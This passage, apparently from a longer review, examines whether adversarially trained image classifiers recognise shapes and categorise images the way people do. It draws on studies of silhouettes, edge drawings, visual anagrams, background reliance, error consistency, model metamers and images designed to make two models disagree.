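| XCiT-S12, standard | 57.8% | 61.9% | 71.1% | 37.5% |
| XCiT-S12, robust (ℓ∞) | 48.8% | 63.8% | 70.8% | 31.9% |
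| XCiT-L12, robust (ℓ∞) | 54.1% | 69.4% | 74.0% | 35.6% |
| People | 47.1% | 75.3% | 91.6% | 87.1% |

People have hardly any lead over robust models on restyled photographs. The ℓ∞-trained WideResNet scores within a point of people, and the robust transformers score higher than people. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so they might do better with more time. The standard XCiT-S12 beat people by almost 11 points, but the adversarially trained version lost most of that lead. Gavrikov and colleagues took the two versions from different sources, so other differences in training may have contributed to the drop.

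People recognise 87% of edge drawings, and no network in the table reaches 40%. All the scores for edge drawings and silhouettes are multiples of 1/160, which suggests 160 images in each set. If so, the ℓ2-trained WideResNet recognised one edge drawing fewer than the standard version, and the ℓ∞-trained one recognised three more. ResNet-18 improved by 15 drawings, but it started from a much lower score and got worse at sketches.

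Adversarial training helps most clearly on silhouettes. ResNet-18 gained 19 points with ℓ2 training, WideResNet-50-2 gained 3 to 7, and XCiT-S12 gained 2. The gains are smaller for models whose standard versions do better, and the robust CNNs all score between 57% and 64%.

The WideResNet's results also show that a preference for shape implies little about performance on line drawings. With ℓ2 training, its shape accuracy on cue-conflict images rose by 25 points, but its score on edge drawings did not change. One would expect this if training had mainly weakened the response to texture. Suppose an image combines a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, and the network's evidence is 3 for "elephant" from the skin and 2 for "cat" from the outline, so it answers "elephant". If training cuts the evidence from the skin to 1, the answer becomes "cat". But the evidence from the outline is still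 2, so the network is no better at recognizing a line drawing of a cat.

### Photographs reduced to solid shapes

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* also warns that a bias measured on conflict images may not carry over to images with only one cue. Chen and colleagues tested this on three kinds of altered photographs. As in their other tests, they used only photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly.

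The black-and-white images were made by reducing each photograph to two brightness levels and tracing the resulting regions. This leaves solid patches of black, including dark areas inside the object and in the background. To make the silhouettes, a separate network marked which pixels belonged to the object. An answer counted as correct if the tested network's top label belonged to the right one of 16 broad classes.

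| Network | Restyled | Black-and-white | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 6.3% | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| AlexNet, robust | 9.1% | 35.3% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 13.7% | 43.5% | 10.2% |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 12.5% | 44.6% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 10.7% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 15.6% | 53.9% | 22.3% |

Chen and colleagues write that the robust networks did better "consistently", but GoogLeNet's result on restyled images is an exception. The gains also vary widely. ResNet-50's score on black-and-white images more than tripled, while GoogLeNet's rose by one point, so quoting only the ResNet-50 figures would overstate the effect.

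These scores are much lower than Gavrikov and colleagues' (22% against 61% for a robust ResNet-50 on silhouettes), largely because the tests differ. Gavrikov and colleagues used the model-vs-human test, which has only 16 classes, whereas Chen and colleagues scored a network's top prediction among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. Chen and colleagues also took their silhouettes straight from a segmentation network, which makes mistakes. In both studies, adversarial training improved ResNet-50's accuracy on silhouettes, but the robust version was still far from reliable.

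### Thin lines contain little coarse structure

One reason a network might improve on filled shapes but not on their outlines may be that a thin line nearly disappears at low frequencies. Suppose a network averages brightness over windows 20 pixels wide. Inside a black silhouette 100 pixels across, the average is fully black. A black line 2 pixels wide fills only a tenth of the window, so the average there is just 10% darker than the white paper. For a network that depends on coarse structure, a line drawing is therefore rather like a photograph at very low contrast, which robust models handle badly.

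Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training left the accuracy of CNNs on edge drawings about the same or improved it, and lowered accuracy only for the transformer XCiT-S12. These results conflict with their explanation for other altered images. By that explanation, adversarial training should lower accuracy on edge drawings too, because they found that the spectrum of these drawings differs from that of photographs mainly at high frequencies.

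Standard models also fail on edge drawings, even though they respond strongly to fine detail, so reliance on low frequencies can't be the whole explanation. It may explain why adversarial training improves performance on silhouettes but not on line drawings.

Robust models may fail on these images because they are unfamiliar, since ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) tested two standard networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, on 40 outline drawings that people named easily. Neither network's first answer was ever correct. VGG-19 included "envelope" among its top five answers for 19 of the drawings, presumably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white. Other answers included "hook", "safety pin" and "syringe". Baker and colleagues suggest that the network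 may be treating the line itself as the object, whereas people see an object filling the space the line encloses.

In the same study, VGG-19 had the right label among its top five for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, but for only 3 of the same shapes drawn as outlines. Filling in a shape evidently helps a standard network as well. The colour of the filling also mattered, and the score fell to 7 with white shapes on black and to 9 with red shapes on white. For a red cannon, the network gave "fire engine". If the network recognised objects by their outlines, the colour inside should have made little difference.

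### Pieces of contour and whole shapes

A standard network that recognises a silhouette may still be using only part of its shape. Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version they rearranged the parts, destroying the overall shape but keeping most of the local curves. In another they kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge. Two groups of ten people, one for each kind of alteration, viewed the altered silhouettes for a second each, mixed with intact silhouettes of other objects, and wrote down what they saw.

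| | VGG-19 (label in its top five) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Jagged edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

VGG-19 failed on the images that people recognized, and vice versa. When the edges were jagged, its answers included poodles and other curly-haired dogs, whose contours look similar up close. Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks detect local features of a contour but have no access to global shape.

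Six images is very few, and the comparison favours the network on the rearranged shapes. VGG-19 had five guesses, while people had to write a name. People also said that the rearranged objects weren't real examples of anything, so someone who recognised the pieces of a violin might reasonably not have written "violin".

None of these networks had adversarial training. A robust network might well tolerate jagged edges better, because they are fine detail. It would then look more human on this test, even if it paid no more attention to how the parts are arranged.

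### The visual-anagram test

Doshi and colleagues directly tested whether models, including adversarially trained ones, are sensitive to how an image's parts are arranged. They used visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces in different positions. For example, the pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

An image generator produces both pictures together, starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. At each step, it estimates what to remove to get a wolf and, with the pieces rearranged, what to remove to get an elephant. It puts the second estimate back into the original order and combines it with the first. The set has 72 pairs covering nine kinds of animal.

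A model gets credit only if it recognises both pictures:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

A model that used only the content of the pieces and ignored their positions would give both pictures the same answer, so it would score zero even if it were right on half of the individual pictures. Guessing at random among nine animals gets both pictures right 1 time in 81, or about 1.2%. Unlike shape bias, this score can't rise just because a model has stopped responding to texture, since both pictures contain the same texture.

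The scores of 86 models ranged from almost nothing to near the human level:

| Model | Configural shape score |
|---|---|
| BagNets (patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels) | 1% to 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with captions | 77.8% |

Moving the pieces creates new patterns where they meet, and a model might recognise an animal from those alone. BagNets are a useful control because they can detect patterns across these seams but can't relate distant parts of the picture. They scored close to chance. ResNet-50 did clearly better, so Baker and colleagues' conclusion that networks have no access to global shape is probably too strong. However, ResNet-50 recognised both pictures in only 12 of the 72 pairs.

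In adversarially trained models, shape bias rose with the perturbation budget, but the configural score stayed flat. Two other methods, training on restyled images and keeping only the most active units in each layer, also raised shape bias a lot but raised the configural score little or not at all.

The flat score doesn't rule out a modest gain in the use of arrangement. One pair is worth 1.4 points, so the test could easily miss a change of a few points. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy in general, which could offset a gain. If a model became a sixth less likely to recognise each picture, its chance of recognising both pictures in a pair would fall by about 30%, assuming the two were independent. But a gain as large as the rise in shape bias would still have shown in the score.

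Robust models lost more accuracy than standard ones when image patches were scrambled, but this does not necessarily mean that they depend on the whole shape. A model can lose the ability to recognise an object from scattered pieces without getting any better at using their arrangement. Scrambling also cuts through the broad regions on which robust models rely.

Whether a network combines information from distant parts of the image seems to matter more. Doshi and colleagues altered DINOv2 so that, in one layer at a time, each patch could draw only on nearby patches. When they did this in the middle layers, the model's configural score collapsed. When they instead blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones, the score hardly changed. They also found that in ResNet-50, right up to the last layer, two pictures made from the same pieces produced more similar activity than two pictures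 of the same animal. In EVA-CLIP, another model trained with captions, the kind of animal began to matter just past the halfway point, and by the later layers two pictures of the same animal produced the more similar activity.

Adversarial training doesn't obviously push models to make such long-range comparisons. It penalises features that a small change can reverse, but a broad patch of colour or a thick piece of contour may survive that change on its own. Architecture alone doesn't determine a model's configural score either. The two ViT-B/16 models in the table have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%), yet one has more than three times the configural score of the other.

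### Do robust models rely more on backgrounds?

Coarse structure in a photograph can belong to the background instead of the object. Sky, grass and water fill large areas, so a model that depends on broad patches may be using them to classify the image.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, measured this on photographs in which annotators had marked the object. They added random noise either to the object (the foreground) or to everything else, and compared the damage:

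relative foreground sensitivity = (accuracy with background noise − accuracy with foreground noise) / (2 × the smaller of a and 1 − a)

Here a is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average, which makes models with different overall noise tolerance comparable. If a model scores 80% with noise in the background and 60% with noise on the object, a is 0.7 and the sensitivity is 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33. A sensitivity of zero would mean that both kinds of noise lowered accuracy equally.

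Robust ResNets had the lowest sensitivity of all the groups tested, far below standard ResNets. Robust models respond unusually to noise, which makes this test hard to interpret. But when the backgrounds were painted grey instead, robust ResNets were again among the models that lost the most accuracy. Saliency maps, which highlight the regions that most influence an answer, didn't reveal the difference, because on average they covered the object about equally well for all kinds of model.

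A follow-up, *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022), tested 20 robust ResNets, half trained under the ℓ2 norm and half under ℓ∞. In the main test, objects were pasted onto backgrounds from either another photograph of the same class or a random one. The fall in accuracy from the first to the second measures reliance on the background. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger fall than their standard counterparts, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones did. For ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its starting value, compared with 9.7% for the standard version.

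In the second test, networks had to tell land birds from water birds after training on pictures in which 95% of the birds had a matching background. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ℓ∞-trained ones lost more accuracy than standard networks when the background didn't match.

Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference between the norms with a linear model. An ℓ2 adversary has to divide its budget among the features a model uses, so using more features makes the model harder to attack. Suppose an object feature and a background feature are equally strong and predict the label equally well. A model can put a weight of 1 on the object, or 0.5 on each. The adversary can lower the model's score for the correct label by ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which is ε if the model uses only the object and about 0.71ε if it also uses the background.

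An ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature at once, and changing one doesn't limit how much it can change the others. The amount it can lower the score depends on the sum of the weights, which is 1 in both cases, so the background offers no protection. But if the background feature is twice as strong as the object feature, a weight of 0.5 on the background alone gives the same score as a weight of 1 on the object, and the adversary can lower that score only half as much. Backgrounds are often strong in this sense because they cover so much of the picture.

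The networks were also tested on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in people's homes. The robust models' accuracy fell by more than their lower accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict. This drop is weaker evidence about backgrounds because ObjectNet also shows objects from odd angles and in unusual positions.

Silhouettes and edge drawings have blank backgrounds, so a model that relies on an object's surroundings loses that evidence. This could explain some of the robust models' errors, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because adversarial training improved accuracy on silhouettes despite their blank backgrounds.

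## Do robust models see and err as people do?

Robust models make slightly more human-like errors than standard models do, and the features they respond to make more sense to people. But the models' decisions still differ widely from human ones. When researchers build images on which two robust models disagree, people agree with one model about as often as with the other. Other robust models, tested on the same images, match individual people less often than people match one another. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the favourable ones compare robust models with standard models, while the unfavourable ones compare robust models with people.

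### Errors on the same images

If robust models recognised objects as people do, they should misclassify the same images. Gavrikov and colleagues tested this on the model-vs-human images using error consistency (κ), where 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Network | κ, standard | κ, robust (ℓ2) | κ, robust (ℓ∞) | Mean accuracy, standard | Mean accuracy, robust (ℓ2) | Mean accuracy, robust (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
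| ResNet-18 | 0.186 | 0.228 | 0.226 | 51.0% | 47.6% | 47.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.179 | 0.239 | 0.247 | 54.5% | 53.0% | 53.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 0.192 | 0.243 | 0.240 | 57.3% | 54.8% | 55.4% |
| XCiT-S12 | 0.195 | not tested | 0.241 | 68.9% | not tested | 60.6% |

Adversarial training raised κ by 0.04 to 0.07 in all four networks. κ between pairs of people averages about 0.43, so adversarial training closed roughly a fifth of the WideResNet's gap to the human level. By comparison, Wolff and colleagues raised κ by 0.09 in a standard transformer just by blurring the test images.

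Klein and colleagues interpret κ as a rate of copying. If two observers are equally accurate, and one copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some images and answers independently on the rest, κ is the share of images copied. On this reading, the robust WideResNet behaves as if it copied a person on about a quarter of the images, while a second person behaves as if they copied the first on 43%. The comparison slightly favours people because their accuracies are usually closer to one another's than to a model's.

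Adversarial training hardly changed raw agreement with people. The standard WideResNet and a person were both right or both wrong on 67.2% of images, compared with 67.3% for the ℓ2-trained version and 67.7% for the ℓ∞-trained one. The rise in κ therefore comes largely from its correction for chance. People get most of these images right, so a less accurate model should agree with them less often by chance. The robust models were less accurate but agreed with people about as often as the standard model did.

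The cue-conflict images, on which only the shape class counts as correct, explain part of the gain. The standard WideResNet is so much less accurate than people on them that κ can't exceed about 0.12. ℓ2 training narrows the accuracy gap and raises the limit to 0.36. But this is only one of 17 sets of images. If they all count equally, even a rise from 0 to 0.36 on this set would add only 0.02 to the average κ, less than half of the gain. The robust models must also err more like people on some of the other sets.

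Adversarially trained models still err much more like other models than like people. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared errors on sketches and found that adversarially trained ResNet-50s fell into one large group with standard CNNs and most transformers, while people formed a separate group. Even models with quite different designs in the large group made similar errors, with a κ of 0.67 between a standard ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. The models closest to people on sketches had learned from hundreds of millions of images and had no adversarial training. The gap remains in more recent models. *LAION-C* reports agreement of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and various families of models on its own distorted images.

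### Images that are equivalent to a model

Error consistency depends on which images the researchers choose. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) instead used the models to generate test images. A metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but produces the same response in an observer, as when two different mixtures of light appear the same colour. For a model metamer, the observer is a network.

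To make a model metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded one layer's response to a photograph. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels over 24,000 steps until the noise produced almost the same activity in that layer. All the later layers then match as well, so the network gives both images the same label. If people can't recognise the result, the network must be insensitive to differences that matter to people.

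Feather and colleagues used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday classes. In each experiment, about 20 people saw images for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and chose among the 16 classes. People recognised metamers from the last layers of standard networks at close to chance (about 6%), and many of these metamers looked like noise. Metamers from robust ResNet-50s and AlexNets were significantly easier to recognise for every type of adversarial training tested, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Feather and colleagues note that a choice among 16 classes inflates the scores, since people can beat chance even on severely distorted images.

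Training on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones brought no comparable benefit. Penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels while generating the metamers made those from a standard AlexNet smoother and easier to recognise, but not as easy as those from a robust one, so smoothness doesn't fully explain the benefit. Shape bias doesn't either, because training on restyled images also raises shape bias but didn't make metamers any easier to recognise.

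Greater robustness didn't reliably improve metamer recognition either. Across 26 vision models, resistance to attack and metamer recognition had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant (p = 0.099).

A model can resist adversarial attacks and still fail the human metamer test, partly because the two involve opposite kinds of mistake. An adversarial attack succeeds when the model gives different labels to two images that look the same to people, whereas a metamer fails the human test when people see a difference between two images that are equivalent to the model. A network could keep the label "dog" under every small change to a dog photograph and also give that label to many patterns that look nothing like a dog.

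Feather and colleagues also tested each model's metamers on other models. The other models mostly failed to recognise metamers from a standard ResNet-50's late layers, but did better on those from robust versions. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove some of a network's own quirks, which would make its metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise.

### Image changes that alter what people see

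If a robust model responds to the same features as people, a change designed to alter the model's answer should also alter people's answers. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), using a standard ResNet-50 and three robust ones trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They altered photographs with PGD attacks on each model and showed them for 200 milliseconds to a total of 119 people, who chose among nine kinds of animal, such as dog, frog, bird and crab.

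Most of the tests used ℓ2 budgets of up to 30, ten times the usual training budget of 3. A perturbation of 30, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 20 steps on the 255-step scale, so it is often visible. It is still small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130, and random changes of this size don't stop people recognising the object.

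Attacks on the standard model had hardly any effect on people. When the attacks targeted the robust model with a training budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal at a perturbation of 30. Gaziv and colleagues found much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on a brief glimpse.

They could also steer people towards a chosen answer. For each photograph, they made a version aimed at each of the eight other animals, and people named the intended animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, did not have this effect. The method also worked on images from outside the nine classes, including photographs from social media, for which people chose the target 55% of the time.

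These results are good evidence that robust models and people share many sensitivities. Features that push the robust network toward "dog" also look like parts of a dog to people. But people typically needed about twice as large a change as the model for their answers to shift as much. More adversarial training didn't remove this difference. Changes made using the model with a training budget of 3 disrupted people's answers more than those made using the models with budgets of 1 or 10.

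The experiment is also one-sided because it tests only changes found using a model. People might respond to many other changes that don't change the model's answer. Even when people and the model respond to the same change, they may switch from one category to another at different points.

### Images built to split robust models

The most direct test of where those switches happen gives a much less favourable result. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images that two robust models confidently put in different classes, then asked people which class was right.

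They used two CNNs (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), all with an ℓ∞ training budget of 4/255. The images came from BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture resembling an ImageNet photograph. The search varied those numbers to minimise

loss = −log(probability of class A in model 1) − log(probability of class B in model 2)

If the first model gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives "garbage truck" 0.8, the loss is 0.33. If the second model gives "garbage truck" only 0.01, the loss is 4.71. A low loss therefore requires both models to be confident in different answers. Changing BigGAN's inputs instead of individual pixels kept the images object-like. An earlier comparison of robust models adjusted pixels directly, and its images were often unrecognisable, so people had no clear answer to compare with the models' answers.

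The eight classes form 56 ordered pairs. Reznik and colleagues kept three images for each combination of class pair and model pair, and with six model pairs this gave 1,008 images. Sixty people judged 168 images each, so ten people saw each image. They chose between the two classes and rated their confidence, with no time limit.

| Compared with a person's answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models, on images built using that model | 48.6% to 51.3% |
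| Each of the four models, on images built using two others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust models, on all images | 60.7% to 73.2% (mean 67.3%) |
| Another person, on all images | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people, on all images | 85.9% |

None of the four models matched people's answers significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing on images built using those models. The ambiguity of the images doesn't explain this, because the models matched people only 45% to 55% of the time even where all ten people agreed. When a person rated an answer "certain", the models matched it 48% to 53% of the time, while the majority answer among the other people matched it about 93% of the time. Accounting for how strongly each model preferred its answer revealed a weak positive relationship with people's judgments for the two CNNs, but no significant one for the transformers.

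### How to read a score of 50%

The 50% figure is partly a result of the experiment's design. The two models behind each image always give opposite answers, and a person must choose one of those answers, so every human answer matches exactly one model. The average over the four models must therefore be about 50%, and it is. Four models that resembled people equally closely would each score about 50%, whether the resemblance was strong or weak.

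An individual model could have scored much higher, though, as Reznik and colleagues showed with a simulation. They generated artificial human answers from one model's preferences, added enough randomness to reproduce the disagreement among real people, and repeated the analysis. The model used to generate the answers matched 85.5% to 87.9% of them on its own targeted images, depending on which of the four models it was. A model that captured the average person's preferences would have stood out in the same way. In the real data, people's answers split fairly evenly for every pair of models, at most 58% to 42%.

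The targeted results therefore show that each of the four models makes confident errors that a search can find, and that none is much closer to people than the others. They can't show how far the models are from people overall. The other results are more informative about that because the design doesn't force them towards 50%. The 17 further models weren't used to make or choose the images, but their average agreement with individual people was 14 points lower than agreement between people (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

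Accuracy under a strong PGD attack ranged from 42% to 64% among these 17 models, but Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between that accuracy and agreement with people. With only 17 models, they could easily have missed a moderate one. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 models on 106 benchmarks of behaviour, brain similarity and task performance. Average similarity to biological vision correlated only weakly with robustness to attack. Scores on benchmarks of selectivity for texture or shape predicted robustness much better, which fits the evidence that adversarial training affects the choice between these cues more than recognition in general.

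### Why shared features don't guarantee shared boundaries

The results of Gaziv and colleagues and of Reznik and colleagues can both be right because adversarial training constrains a model only near its training images. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 limits a perturbation to an ℓ2 length of about 6, whereas two photographs are typically about 130 apart. The training objective doesn't directly specify an answer for the many images that lie between photographs but outside this budget.

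Suppose a line of images runs from a photograph of a lion, at 0, to one of a truck, at 130. Training requires the right label only within 6 of each end, so a model can meet the requirement with its boundary anywhere from 6 to 124. Now suppose one robust model switches from "lion" to "truck" at 40, another at 90, and people at 70:

| Position | First model | Second model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
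| 5 | lion | lion | lion |
| 60 | truck | lion | lion |
| 80 | truck | lion | truck |
| 125 | truck | truck | truck |

People and both models agree on images near the photographs. A search for images on which the models disagree will find them between 40 and 90, where people sometimes agree with one model and sometimes with the other. Moving an image far enough from the lion towards the truck changes the answer for people and both models. People need a change of 70 and the first model needs 40, a difference much like the one Gaziv and colleagues measured. The same direction of change can therefore affect people and models even when their boundaries are quite different.

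What a model learns from small changes to photographs can carry over to larger ones. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, the changes that altered people's answers were up to ten times as large as the largest allowed in training. Robust models also don't fully learn to resist changes within their training limit. The four models in the disagreement experiment classified only 42% to 62% of ImageNet photographs correctly under a strong set of attacks within that limit.

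### How much these images tell us about ordinary ones

The average agreement of 67% comes from a sample of hard cases, because the search kept only images on which two strong models disagreed. It isn't an estimate for ordinary photographs, where a robust model would rarely mistake a lion for a garbage truck. People also agree less on these hard images than they would on clear photographs.

Agreement between pairs of the 17 further models averaged 67.2%, almost the same as their agreement with people. The search could also have made these models look worse than they are if they shared the errors of the four models used to build the images, but then they should have agreed with one another more than with people. Many of the errors must instead be specific to individual models, as Feather and colleagues also concluded from their metamers.

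Reznik and colleagues tested only robust models, so their results don't show whether adversarial training brought these models closer to people or further away. In 2020, Tal Golan, a member of the team, and two other researchers compared standard and adversarially trained models using small images of digits and objects. When they designed images to make a standard model and an adversarially trained one disagree, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. That fits the gains in error consistency and metamer recognition, which are also measured against standard models.

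The type of adversarial training may also matter. The main models in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment were all ℓ2-trained, and ℓ∞-trained models were significantly worse at steering people's answers. The disagreement experiment used only ℓ∞-trained models. ℓ2-trained models might agree with people somewhat more often, but nobody has yet run that experiment with them.

A different training objective might constrain category boundaries in regions farther from the photographs. A discriminative classifier learns only which label fits an image, whereas a generative one also learns which images are likely, which gives it some information about what lies between the examples. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, 2026) trained networks with 11 different mixtures of the two objectives, keeping the architecture and data fixed within each comparison. On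 each of their six tests of similarity to people, including error consistency and shape bias, the best network was trained with a mixture rather than either objective alone. They didn't test these networks on images built to make models disagree, so it is still unknown whether a mixture would bring category boundaries closer to human ones.
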